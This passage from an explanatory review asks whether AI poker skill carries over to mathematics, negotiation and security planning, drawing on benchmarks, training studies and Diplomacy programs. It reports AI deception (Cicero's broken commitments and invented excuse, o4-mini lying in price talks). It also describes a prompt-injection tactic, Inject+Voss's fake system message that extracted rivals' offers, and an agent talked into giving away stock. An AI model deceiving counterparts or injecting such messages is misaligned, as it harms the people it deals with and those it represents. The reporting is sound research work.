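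Every model lost, but the best did about as well as the older program Slumbot, which lost 19.4 bb/100 to the same opponent. The models are harder to compare with people, because the specialists who lost 14.7 bb/100 were playing a different program, Libratus. (The folding strategy lost a little less than the usual 75 bb/100 because it checked when there was no bet to fold to.)

Reasoning was expensive, and more of it did not clearly improve play. GPT-5.4 took more than seven minutes per hand on average, and its 5,000 hands cost $1,915. GPT-5.3 lost 18.2 bb/100 at its high reasoning setting and 16 at extra-high, a difference well within the margin of error, though extra-high cost 3.6 times as much.

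In June 2026, GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard* showed that no language model had won yet. Much stronger models came out that autumn, so these scores, which are for models from spring 2026, may understate what current models can do.

### Misread cards and predictable bets

Some of the losses came from misreading the cards. In about 2% of hands, GPT-5.3 mistook two cards of different suits for two of the same suit, or the reverse. The mistake usually happened at the start of the hand and affected the decisions that followed. Provost and colleagues saw it in every model they tested, and GPT-4 sometimes misread its whole hand.

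The models also played too predictably. When GPT-5.3 was the big blind and faced a raise, it raised again with only the very best starting hands and called with almost all the rest. An opponent who noticed could safely fold most hands whenever it raised again. The models seem to look for the best action for the cards they hold, without considering which other hands they would play the same way. GTO Wizard AI does not exploit mistakes in how often a player raises, calls or folds, so the scores do not reflect them.

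In *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026) blame language models' unbalanced poker play on their training text. Forum posts and coaching examples usually discuss one memorable hand and recommend one action. They rarely list all the hands with which a player should bet, or how often to bet each one. When the team trained a Qwen model on posts from a large poker forum, the model learned vocabulary and rules of thumb but not balanced play.

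The team then queried a solver about more than 250 million decisions and turned its answers into short written rules. With these rules, language models in eight configurations named the solver's most frequent action 76% of the time, up from 57%. Their probabilities also came about twice as close to the solver's. However, the solver helped select the rule for each hand, so the result shows that models can follow good advice about mixing, but not that they can work out a balanced strategy themselves.

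### Knowing and doing

Language models can often explain poker much better than they play it. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) argue that the hard part is deciding which of several sound principles to follow in a particular hand. They call this the decision-binding problem. For example, the cost of a call may favour one action, the public cards another and the opponent's earlier bets a third.

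Their system, PokerSkill, does much of the sorting before the model acts:

1. Ordinary code reads the cards and the betting. It assigns the hand to one of 23 classes and the betting to one of about 60 patterns.
2. The code retrieves only the advice that fits, from a library written by experienced players. Before the flop, this includes a table of how often to raise, call or fold with each hand.
3. The code works out which actions are reasonable.
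4. The model chooses among those actions, and the code checks that the choice is legal.

The third step uses a budget. Each class of hand starts with one allowance for betting and another for calling, and

remaining budget = starting budget − total weight of the bets so far,

where bigger bets weigh more. A player who has paired the highest card on the board can usually bet in two of the three rounds after the flop and call in all three. A middling pair can call in only one or two. Models tend to make choices that look reasonable in each round but don't fit together, and the budget prevents some of this.

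Li and colleagues tested PokerSkill against GTO Wizard AI in April and May 2026. PokerSkill does not consult a solver during play, although its authors had learned from solvers. The table gives each player's loss in mbb/hand.

| Player | With a general poker prompt | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 132 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 170 | 87 |
| The rules with no language model | – | 132 |

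GPT-5.5 improved by 75 mbb/hand, which is about 2.3 times the standard error, so the improvement is probably real. Claude Opus 4.7's improvement is only about 1.2 times its standard error and could be luck.

GPT-5.5 with the rules did better than either the model or the rules alone, so the model must have added something. However, the version without a model always took the first action on its list, and a better way of choosing might have narrowed the gap. Li and colleagues conclude that language models already have much of the knowledge they need and mainly lack a way to apply it. The experiment only partly supports this, because PokerSkill also gave the models exact frequencies that they may never have learned, kept them from many poor actions and identified their hands for them. In one hand from the GTO Wizard tests, Claude Opus 4.6 had three fours but wrote that it held a king and a queen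 and had "complete air" (a worthless hand), a mistake that better judgment about principles would not have fixed.

The models' written reasoning gives more direct evidence of a gap between knowing and doing. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, ICLR 2026) describes a hand in which the small model Qwen2.5-3B wrote that its cards were weak and that folding was best, and then raised. Another language model graded the reasoning of five models on a scale from 0 to 2. In Leduc hold'em, the models scored between 1.53 and 1.87 for matching their actions to their reasoning, and between 0.18 and 1.73 for getting the facts right. They usually did what their reasoning recommended, and wrong facts were the bigger problem.

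*Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, November 2026) tested the gap without relying on a model's explanations. Three fairly small models played five simple games, including Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em. At every decision, the researchers asked the model for an action and, in a separate request, for the probability of each thing the opponent might be hiding. They then calculated which actions would be best if those probabilities were right.

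By this standard, the models chose the best action 39% to 53% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% for random choice. In some games, a model took the same action whatever the situation. In the games where their actions varied, two of the models beat chance by 17 and 19 percentage points, and the third did slightly worse than chance. A model may have acted on a belief it didn't state when asked separately, so the mismatch doesn't prove that it failed to use its beliefs. The leading models are far larger than these and may be more consistent.

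### Do poker scores predict other scores?

Among language models that differ widely in ability, poker scores rise along with scores on most other tests. In less than three years, OpenAI's best result against GTO Wizard AI improved from −136 to −16 bb/100, while its models became much better at mathematics and coding. This is weak evidence of a specifically strategic skill, because scores on almost any test that GPT-4 did poorly on would show the same trend.

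Among models of similar strength, one poker ranking poorly predicts even other poker rankings. In December 2025, Vals AI's *Poker Agent* ranked 17 models on 20,000 hands at ten-player tables. GPT-5.2 came first, but GPT-5.1 finished seven places below the older GPT-5. Vals AI says the test does not replace evaluating models on real professional tasks.

Some of these reversals are luck. Li and colleagues find it paradoxical that GPT-5.4 lost more than GPT-5.3, but the difference of 18 mbb/hand is less than half its standard error.

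Other reversals depend on what a test measures. *Evaluating LLMs as Poker Players* (Sattiraju, 2026) gave seven models 11,000 poker situations and compared their answers with a solver's. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the solver's action 59% of the time, compared with 49% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a more capable model that could also reason briefly before answering. Qwen2.5-7B came last with 27%, yet it did best when the right action was to call, because it called far too often. In *Poker Arena* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 won $15,730 in chips and finished first in 14 of 50 sessions, but came fifth of seven on average across nine measures of poker skill.

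Different games can also produce different rankings. In February 2026 Google DeepMind and Kaggle added poker and Werewolf to Game Arena, a public site that ranks language models at games. In Werewolf, villagers try to work out through discussion which players are secretly werewolves. Kelly (2026) argues in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that mastering diverse games demonstrates a range of cognitive skills, and reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the rankings in both chess and Werewolf. But in GTO Wizard's poker test, published the next month, Gemini 3 Pro lost 30 bb/100, nearly twice as much as GPT-5.3. The comparison is loose because GTO Wizard also tested newer models that Game Arena had not ranked.

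In June 2026, GPT-5.4 Nano scored 68 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 40 on MTG Auto Deck's *MTG Bench* (2026), a hobby test of the card game Magic, which also has hidden cards. Nano had done far worse at poker than a player who always folds. Its reasoning settings may have differed between the tests, but the result is hard to explain if models have a single skill at hidden-information games.

The clearest comparison is with GTO Wizard AI, a superhuman poker program that can do nothing else. In spring 2026 it beat leading language models that could do advanced mathematics and security work, so high general ability did not guarantee strong poker. This counts against the transfer view's prediction about language models and fits the methods view that poker is a poor guide to a model's other skills. A good poker score does suggest that a language model is large and recent, but a buyer would normally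 know that already.

A very bad poker decision can reveal more about a model than a good score. In September 2026, the blogger backnotprop tested Jev, an AI model sold for making decisions (*Jev is the 🐠 at the poker table*). Jev had a straight, and the blogger told it that the opponent had a flush, which is a better hand. All five times, Jev answered that it was ahead and bet everything. Comparing two known hands takes no strategic skill, so anyone planning to use the model for other decisions has reason to test it carefully first.

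### Training on poker to get better at mathematics

A more direct test is to train a model on poker and see what else improves. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) did this with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model trained on text but not further trained to follow instructions. The model played Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck, against itself and wrote out its reasoning before each action. Training made the winner's responses more likely and the loser's less likely, adjusting for any advantage from playing first or second.

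The model saw no mathematics problems during this training, yet its average score on eight tests, six of them in mathematics, rose from 34.0 to 43.4. Its score on problems from AMC-23, a school mathematics competition, rose from 42.4% to 61.2%. Adding tic-tac-toe and a simple bargaining game to the training raised the average to 44.5. Training the model instead to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the average less, to 39.7.

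Liu and colleagues suggest that poker taught the model ways of reasoning that are also useful in mathematics. For example, a player with the lowest card who faces a bet can work through the two cases and see that folding loses one chip and calling loses two. In the later stages of training, 72% of the reasoning in games and 71% of the solutions to mathematics problems used this kind of case analysis. Calculating expected values carried over less well, appearing in 78% of the game reasoning but only 28% of the mathematics.

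The model may have gained mainly by learning to work through a problem and give a usable answer, which let it show mathematical ability it already had. Before training, it won fewer games of both Kuhn poker and tic-tac-toe than a player who moved at random. Models with more previous training improved much less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 points on average, and a model already trained to reason gained 1.4. Liu and colleagues reply that practice against a random opponent did not help and that practice against a fixed model helped less than self-play, so learning how to take part in a game can't explain the whole gain.

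Hidden information does not seem to be why the training helped either. Liu and colleagues also trained versions of the model on a single game each and tested them against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. At the bargaining game, the untrained model won 16% of the time, the version trained on poker won 29%, and the version trained on tic-tac-toe, which has no hidden information, won 31%.

In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) tried to repeat SPIRAL's main result by running its published code on the same model and the same three games, but they did not find the reported improvement. The trained model scored 45% on AMC-23, compared with 50% before training. That test has only 40 questions, so the drop amounts to two answers. The result on a larger test of 500 mathematics problems is more worrying, because the trained model scored about 71%, while Liu and colleagues had reported 78% after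 training and 73% before it. Differences in how the two teams ran the tests might explain part of this, but the size of SPIRAL's benefit is now in doubt.

Feng and colleagues think that rewarding only wins teaches too many habits that are specific to one game. They had GPT-4 grade the model's reasoning, and calculated the training signal as

signal = game result × generality + 0.2 × development.

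The game result is measured against what a player in that position usually gets. Generality runs from 0 to 1, and is low for reasoning such as "a king beats a queen" and high for reasoning that lists the cases and calculates expected values. Development runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the reasoning deepens during a game. With this change, the model scored 60% on AMC-23, and its score on another mathematics competition, AIME 2024, rose from 10% to 20%. But GPT-4's grading now rewarded the kind of reasoning that mathematics needs, so the gain may owe as much to the grading as to the games.

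Self-play does not reliably improve a language model's poker either. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate expert play, then had it learn from the results of self-play. Its loss over 100 games against a near-equilibrium program fell from 36 chips to 14 in Kuhn poker, but rose from 68.5 to 103.5 in the larger game of Leduc hold'em.

### What tools change

The models in GTO Wizard's test had to play without help, but a person who wanted to win at poker with a language model would give it a solver. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to use one in a system called ToolPoker. The model sends the situation to a program that returns a near-equilibrium action, the chance of winning and the opponent's likely hands. The model then explains its decision and acts.

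The table shows chips lost over 100 games against near-equilibrium programs.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Leduc hold'em | Heads-up hold'em with fixed bet sizes |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 68.5 | 101.0 |
| Trained on expert play and solver feedback, no tools | 34.0 | 70.2 |
| With a solver (ToolPoker) | 3.0 | 5.0 |

A hundred games is too small a sample for the last row to show exactly how close the model came to the solver. The close result is hardly surprising, since the model's main task was to request an answer and use it, much as people do when they cheat online with real-time assistance.

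Training can instead put some of a solver's knowledge into the model itself. In *SpinGPT*, Maugin and Cazenave (2025) trained a language model to play a three-player form of poker, using 320,000 decisions by expert players and 270,000 hands generated by a solver. The model's choice matched the solver's on 78% of decisions, which leaves many chances for mistakes over a long match.

A model could also write its own poker program. *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, by Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues, tested this by having language models from 2025 write programs over five rounds of improvement. The programs then played each other at six-player tables, and Claude 4 Sonnet's came first. The tournament compared the programs only with one another, so it doesn't show that any of them was strong. But the algorithm and the computing need not be obstacles for a capable coding agent, because researchers have published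 CFR in full and the blueprint for Pluribus took little computing to produce.

In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *AI enthusiast builds GPT-6 Astra-powered bot to take on Balatro's Gold Stake* described a bot that used GPT-6 Astra and Python tools to beat the hardest difficulty of Balatro repeatedly. Balatro is a one-player video game based on poker hands, so the bot didn't have to bluff or hide anything.

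A model's poker score without tools is a poor forecast of what an agent built on it could do, even at poker. A model that misreads suits and never randomizes its play can still win if it runs a program that reads the cards correctly and randomizes properly. The agent's performance then depends on whether a suitable program exists or the agent can write one. Such a program is much easier to find or write for a game with fixed rules than for a negotiation.

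## Do the results predict skill at negotiation?

According to the transfer view, self-play and search should be able to produce expert negotiators. The main obstacle is that most negotiations are general-sum games, in which two sound strategies can do badly when played against each other.

### How sound strategies can clash

Suppose a seller will accept 40 or more for an item and a buyer will pay up to 100. Each names a price without seeing the other's. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the seller's price; otherwise they don't trade.

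If both name 80, the seller gains 40 and the buyer gains 20. Neither can do better by changing only their own price. A higher demand or a lower offer would prevent the trade, a lower demand would cost the seller money, and a higher offer would not help the buyer. The same is true at every price from 40 to 100, so all of these prices are equilibria. But if the seller demands 80 and the buyer offers 60, they don't trade and lose a combined gain of 60, even though each is playing part of an equilibrium.

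In a two-player zero-sum game, players do no worse if they choose different equilibria. Two poker programs can work out different equilibria and still break even against each other on average.

The difference matters for self-play. Two copies of a bargaining program that train together might settle on 80, while two copies in another training run settle on 60. Programs from the two runs would then never reach a deal with each other, even though each always reaches one with its own copy. Longer training would not help, because neither program is making a mistake that playing against its own copy could reveal.

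Some rules narrow the range. If the two sides take turns making offers and lose something by delaying, theory predicts a single price. For example, if each round of delay shrinks the gains by a tenth and both sides know everything, a seller who makes the first offer should get 10/19 of the 60, for a price of about 72. But real negotiators seldom know how patient the other side is or how much it values a deal.

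Private valuations can also prevent worthwhile deals even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose a seller values an item at 40 and can make one final offer. The seller doesn't know the buyer's limit, which is 100 with 60% probability and 60 otherwise. Demanding 100 earns the seller 36 on average, while demanding 60 earns 20 for certain. The seller should therefore demand 100, even though this loses a worthwhile deal 40% of the time. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares language models with an equilibrium for supply-chain bargaining with private information. In that equilibrium, the two sides agree within two rounds whenever both can gain, but the models took about three rounds on average.

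Negotiators also talk, and talk is hard to model because anyone can say anything. Whether a promise is believable depends largely on what happens later. Suppose a supplier could gain 50 once by delivering shoddy goods, but would lose a customer who brings in 30 per deal. The supplier earns more by being honest if the chance of a further deal after each one is above 62.5%. A program has to estimate that chance from the customer's behaviour, because no set of rules specifies it.

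### Diplomacy without words

The board game Diplomacy lies between poker and real negotiation. Like poker, it has fixed rules and an exact simulator, but its players also negotiate. Seven players control European powers just before the First World War and compete for territories called supply centers. They talk in private before each turn and then submit their orders simultaneously. Nothing forces them to keep their promises. The powers start out fairly equal, so players need allies, but they are all trying to win, so alliances tend to break.

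Brown and other researchers at Meta first worked on a version in which players can't send messages. In 2021 they trained a program for it entirely by self-play, and found that its strategy was incompatible with those of programs trained on human games. The reason is probably the same as in the bargaining example. Even without messages, players have conventions, such as supporting a neighbour's unit to propose an alliance. Copies of a program that train together can develop different conventions, which work just as well among themselves but which a human partner won't understand.

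The researchers addressed this by penalizing the program for departing from human play. They used the same kind of penalty as in DeepNash's training, but took the reference strategy from a network trained to imitate people. The program therefore departs from human habits only where it expects the gain to outweigh the penalty.

The resulting program, Diplodocus, entered a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Both versions scored higher on average than anyone who had played more than two games. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) gives the impressions of Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Meta's later program, Cicero. In his view, Diplodocus often used strategies that experienced players avoid, even though it was anchored to human examples. For instance, it played Germany, traditionally a land power, mainly with fleets. It also signaled cooperation with moves that had no tactical purpose.

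### How Cicero planned and talked

Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, played the full game with messages in ordinary English. On each turn it did roughly the following:

1. It predicted each player's likely moves from the board and the conversation so far.
2. It searched for moves that would do well against those predictions, again with a penalty for straying from human play.
3. A language model trained on human games wrote messages that fitted a plan, which covered both Cicero's own moves and the moves it wanted from the other player.
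4. Filters discarded messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or gave away too much.
5. As replies came in, Cicero updated its predictions and planned again.

Cicero based its messages on its plan, so it mostly discussed moves it was actually considering. The conversation also affected the plan, because an offer of help made some of the other player's moves more likely.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league whose members did not know one of them was a program. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, 2024). This was a strong result against ordinary league players, but it didn't show whether Cicero won by talking or by moving its pieces well.

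### Tactics or persuasion?

To find out, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 more games, each with two to four humans and with copies of Cicero in the other seats. The players knew that programs were taking part. Before each round of talks, they entered the moves they intended to make. The researchers counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if a player made a suggested move that was not in their original plan. They also used software that translated messages into moves to check whether players had done what they said they would.

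| | Cicero | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Games won, out of seats played | 20 of 99 | At most 4 of 69 |
| Success when trying to persuade a human | 10.9% | 21.1% |
| Messages to humans that broke a commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Messages to humans that the recipient thought were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |

Cicero won 20 games, but it held 59% of the seats and would have won about 14 if all players had been equally good. The probability of it winning 20 or more by luck would then be about 1%, so Cicero was probably the better player. Even so, it succeeded at persuasion only half as often as people did.

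In another 180 games, all seven players were copies of Cicero and only three could send messages. The most useful type of message gained a player an estimated 0.2 supply centers, an effect that could easily be zero. Playing France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8 centers. Messages might matter more with human partners, since copies of the same program tend to make the same predictions about each other even without messages. Still, both experiments suggest that Cicero won mainly through tactics, the part of Diplomacy most like the games that programs had already mastered.

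Cicero's honesty is disputed. Meta tried to make it honest, but in *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues accuse it of premeditated deception. In one game, Cicero played France and made a commitment that they say it never intended to keep. In another case, after an outage took it offline for ten minutes, Cicero explained its absence by mentioning a girlfriend.

Those examples show that Cicero could mislead people, while the 24 games give a better idea of how often it did. It broke commitments about half as often as people did with each other. This measure is rough, because only about half of the messages the software flagged were broken commitments, and some of those came from an innocent change of plan. People thought Cicero lied more than humans did, but they were poor judges, spotting only five of the 45 lies that humans told each other. They may simply have distrusted a program. They also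 deceived it more, lying in about 5% of their messages to Cicero and 2% of those to other people. A company that sends an agent to negotiate may find that the other side is less honest with the agent than it would be with an employee.

### When agents bargain with each other

Language models can now negotiate without a board game or a separate planner. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest competition so far, in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents conducted 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, each agent negotiated with every other agent over a rental contract, an employment contract and the price of a chair. The chair negotiation was only about price, but the contracts had several terms, so both sides could gain by conceding the terms that mattered less to them. The organizers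 scored agents on their own gains, the two sides' combined gains, how satisfied the other agent was and how quickly they finished.

Agents with warmer instructions did better overall because they reached more deals, though they earned slightly less per deal than colder agents. Agents with more dominant instructions got better terms, but their talks failed more often. One agent, The Art of the Deal, was told to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that other agents routinely walked away from it. Like the seller who holds out for 80, it lost deals by demanding too much.

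The overall winner, NegoMate, had instructions to work out its goals, the value of each term and when to walk away before each negotiation. It did this in a chain of thought hidden from the other side. It won the most points in the negotiations with several terms, and the agents it faced were among the most satisfied.

Another successful agent, Inject+Voss, cheated by sending a message that looked like a system instruction. The message asked the other agent to list its opening, middle and final offers, and promised that the answers would stay hidden. Many agents complied. A seller who learns that a buyer will pay 100 can demand 99, much as a poker player who sees the opponent's cards no longer has to guess. The trick helped Inject+Voss take a large share of the gains, but the agents it dealt with were among the least satisfied.

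These results have limits. The people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better instructions in other ways. The agents never negotiated again with a partner who remembered their past dealings, so a reputation for trickery couldn't hurt them later. The agents also provided the satisfaction ratings themselves, although these correlated moderately well with human ratings in a check (0.58).

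In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded real goods for 69 employees, who each had a budget of $100. The employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and the agents then made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without consulting them again. Anthropic ran the market four times, and in two runs it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the average price was about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

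Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic controlled for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. People with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice, and they rated their deals as just as fair. Of the 28 people who were represented once by each model, 11 preferred the deals Haiku got them. Anthropic was testing its own products on volunteers from its staff, but the random assignment makes the price gap fairly convincing. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports a smaller gap, with retail buyers who had weaker agents paying around 2% more.

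Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel in which employees' agents traded books, found a different weakness. Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their owners. After a five-minute chat, an agent correctly predicted which of two books its owner would prefer 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A poker program doesn't have this problem because the rules define exactly what each pot is worth.

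In December 2026 Yale publicized an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) notes that the announcement did not name the models or identify which did best, so it doesn't yet help explain what makes an agent win.

### When agents bargain with people

Pitting agents against trained negotiators is a better test of expert skill. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had business students negotiate with GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. Each side had private instructions giving the value of every possible term and what it would get by walking away. The researchers measured how the two sides divided the pie, which is their combined gain over having no deal.

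In 68 sessions negotiating the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the pie. In the example with limits of 40 and 100, a buyer with that share would pay about 64, compared with 70 under an equal split. The result is significant, but GPT-5 was always the buyer, so some of its advantage may have come from the role.

The other case was a job offer with several terms, and each student played either the recruiter or the candidate. GPT-5 had extra software that tracked the talks and planned its tactics, while the students had just taken lessons in this kind of negotiation. GPT-5 took 46.2% of the pie in 40 sessions. The students' small lead could easily be luck, and the sample is too small to show that the two were equal. In a post titled *PieArena Language Agents Negotiating Against Yale MBAs*, the developers say their agents "outperform trained Yale MBAs", which is true of the price negotiation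 but not of the job offer.

The total value of a deal matters as well as each side's share. In a similar job negotiation, 23 pairs of students achieved 87% of the maximum total value on average, while GPT-5 achieved 96% when it negotiated with itself. Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 80% in the same test, or 90% with the planning software. Two copies of a model may share assumptions, as the copies of a self-play program do, so the models' scores don't show how much value they could achieve with a person or a different model.

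Zhu and colleagues also used a language model to look for lies in negotiations between models. Lying was more common when price was the only term, probably because claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check. OpenAI's o4-mini lied in 47% of price negotiations and 6% of those with several terms. Models that lied more than their opponents got a slightly larger share of the value, while making a better impression went with a slightly smaller share. Of these negotiations, those over price alone most resemble poker, because they are zero-sum once both sides want a deal.

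### Where calculation does better

Purpose-built agents can negotiate better than language models. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 216 people, several leading language models and purpose-built Bayesian agents in the same trading games. A Bayesian agent tracks the probability of each thing it can't observe and uses those probabilities to calculate its best offer. These agents gained the most, by making aggressive proposals that others often rejected. People and language models gained about the same amount, although the language models traded more cautiously.

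*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) reports a similar advantage for specialized programs in a simulated freight market. A program that had learned from data earned carriers an average margin of 68.6, and one that used mathematical optimization earned 63.9. Llama 3.2, a very small language model with a billion parameters, lost 18.1 and found a match only 38% of the time. We can learn little about leading models from such a small one, but the results show that a program doesn't need conversational skill to do well when offers are just numbers.

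Larger models still pay more than they have to. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models run a simulated online business for a year and bargain with its suppliers. A model that accepted every opening price would have kept 50% of the available bargaining range. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, kept 81%, and the worst, Kimi K2.6, kept 60%. No model got a supplier down to its lowest price.

### Agents in use

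Companies already use AI agents that are not yet expert negotiators. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use them for supplier deals, according to MIT Sloan. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) describes agents negotiating supplier contracts and says companies now have to decide how much authority to give them.

Adoption is weak evidence of skill, however. Vaccaro and colleagues note that Walmart's system handles more supplier contracts than people could deal with individually. Without the agent, many of those suppliers would probably get a standard form rather than an expert negotiator. An agent can be worth having if it saves a little on each of thousands of contracts, just as a poker bot can make money even if it can't beat a professional. To show that its agent bargains well, a company would have to randomly assign similar suppliers to the agent or to human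 buyers, then compare the terms and how well the suppliers kept to them.

Deployed agents are also easy to exploit in ways that have nothing to do with strategy. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* talked an agent that ran a shop into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Nobody could talk Libratus into giving away its chips. In an example from Stanford HAI, an agent agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when the buyer it represented wanted to spend $500.

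### How the three views fare

Diplomacy is the closest anyone has come to a fair test of the transfer view. The researchers had complete rules, an exact simulator and a leading poker expert on the team, but they still needed data from human games to build a program that could work with people, because self-play can't show which equilibrium people play. When a negotiation consists only of offers with known values, as in the trading games, programs that calculate can still beat both people and language models. The builders were right about that kind of negotiation, but most business deals aren't like that.

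Some people who expect the game results to carry over to negotiation worry that AI systems will discover deception for themselves. Cicero and the models in PieArena misled others when it could help them, but both had learned from human text, so they may have copied the deception from it.

The no-transfer view correctly implies that Libratus's win was little help in predicting which systems would negotiate well. Its list of what poker supplies also explains several of the failures, including agents that didn't know what their owners wanted. But negotiation has proved easier for AI than the list suggests. GPT-5 matched trained students without an exact simulator of human negotiators or a guarantee that the two sides' interests were opposed.

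The methods view fits the results best, though not on every point. It predicted that general models would lead and that planning before acting would help, as planning did for NegoMate and the weaker models in PieArena. The Diplomacy programs also used search and a penalty of the kind that later helped Ataraxos master Stratego. But the view also implies slow progress where deals are hard to score, and language models still became respectable negotiators. They may have learned enough from the negotiations, advice and arguments in their training text. That would explain why they do about as well as students but not clearly better, though nobody has tested this explanation directly.

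### Measuring both skills in one system

Liu and colleagues' training experiment is the most direct evidence on whether poker skill is related to negotiating skill. Practicing poker improved a small model's bargaining no more than practicing tic-tac-toe did, but the bargaining game was much simpler than a contract negotiation.

Grok 4's results in two separate tests hint that poker and negotiation do not draw on a single strategic skill. It did significantly better than pairs of students at creating joint gains in PieArena's job negotiation, but hardly better than a player who folds every hand in GTO Wizard's poker test. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one model whose settings may have differed between the tests.

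A proper study would test the same models, with the same settings and tools, at both poker and negotiation. At least one poker opponent should adapt, so that predictable play loses chips. The negotiations should have private valuations and human partners, and each model should play both roles. Some negotiations should be only about price and others should leave room for joint gains, since poker skill might help with one kind and not the other.

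The researchers would also have to adjust for general ability, because newer models tend to do better at everything. GTO Wizard and PieArena each tested 13 models. A study of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a link only if the correlation remaining after this adjustment was about 0.73 or higher. To have the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, it would need about 30 models. Alternatively, researchers could make three copies of one model, train one on poker and another on a game without hidden information, and leave the third as it was. All three would then negotiate with people who don't know which copy they are facing.

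## Do the results predict skill at security and military tasks?

Security agencies were using game theory long before a program beat professionals at no-limit poker. In 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using software from the University of Southern California to decide where to put road checkpoints and when to send out dog patrols. In 2011 the US Coast Guard adopted a related program for its patrols in Boston. The Transportation Security Administration and the Los Angeles Metro Rail have also used such software, according to the US Army, which funded research of this kind.

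### One patrol, two targets

Suppose one patrol has to guard two targets, worth 6 and 3 to an attacker who can strike only one of them. An attack on a guarded target gains nothing. If the patrol covers the first target with probability p, the attacker gains on average

6(1 − p) from the first target and 3p from the second.

The patrol does best at p = 2/3, where the attacker gains 2 on average from either target. Guarding only the more valuable target would let the attacker take 3 from the other every time. Choosing which to guard by coin toss would be no better, since the attacker could strike the more valuable target and gain 6 half the time, an average of 3.

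An attacker can watch the patrol for months, work out the exact probabilities and still gain no more than 2, as long as they can't predict where the patrol will be on the day of the attack.

The calculation depends on the two values being right, and in practice somebody has to estimate what a ferry or an airport terminal is worth to a terrorist. If the second target is really worth 6, the attacker will strike there and gain 4 on average, because the patrol is absent two thirds of the time. Choosing the patrol's location by coin toss would have held the attacker's average gain to 3, so in this case the optimized schedule does worse than one that took no calculation.

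It is also hard to find out whether a schedule works, since a port may go decades without an attack whether its patrols are good or bad. The Coast Guard asked a team to study Boston's patrols as an attacker would, before and after the change, and the team judged the new patrols a better deterrent. This is useful evidence, but the team was on the same side as the patrols, and other things about the patrols may have changed too. The U.S. Army also credits game theory with helping to reduce the poaching of elephants in Uganda and tigers in Southeast Asia. Poaching is common enough to count, so it provides a better test of a schedule than terrorism does.

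The patrol programs support the builders' claim that equilibrium calculations are useful in security. But they do not build on Libratus, which came ten years after the airport's program. These patrol games are small enough for ordinary optimization software to solve, and the hard part is choosing the payoff values.

### Strategy Robot

Sandholm tried to apply the poker methods to defence. Simonite (2019) reports in *A Poker-Playing Robot Goes to Work for the Pentagon* that Sandholm founded Strategy Robot in early 2018 to adapt his laboratory's technology for government use, including war games and military planning. That August, the company received a two-year US Army contract worth up to $10 million. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Strategy Robot and a sister company for commercial uses hold exclusive licences to Libratus's technology.

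When Facebook collaborated on Pluribus, it announced that the program's poker code would not be used for defence applications. A spokesman told Quartz that defence had been "front and center" during the Libratus project. The promise required little sacrifice, since Sandholm's company was selling the ideas behind the program, not its poker code.

Very little is public about how well Strategy Robot's products have worked. Carnegie Mellon University has said that the company "develops and fields" products for defence and intelligence, which implies that somebody uses them. Some of these products exploit opponents' mistakes, which Libratus made little attempt to do. In *Can AI be trusted in warfare?*, CBS News asked Sandholm whether the principles behind AI poker were now being used in a real war. He declined to discuss the current war but said yes for "military strategy operations and tactics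 in general".

So there is a military customer and probably some use, but no published result comparable to the poker match in Pittsburgh. The lack of published results is weak evidence either way, because a military would have good reasons to keep quiet about a superhuman planner, and also about a disappointing one it had paid for.

### What Libratus would need in order to plan a battle

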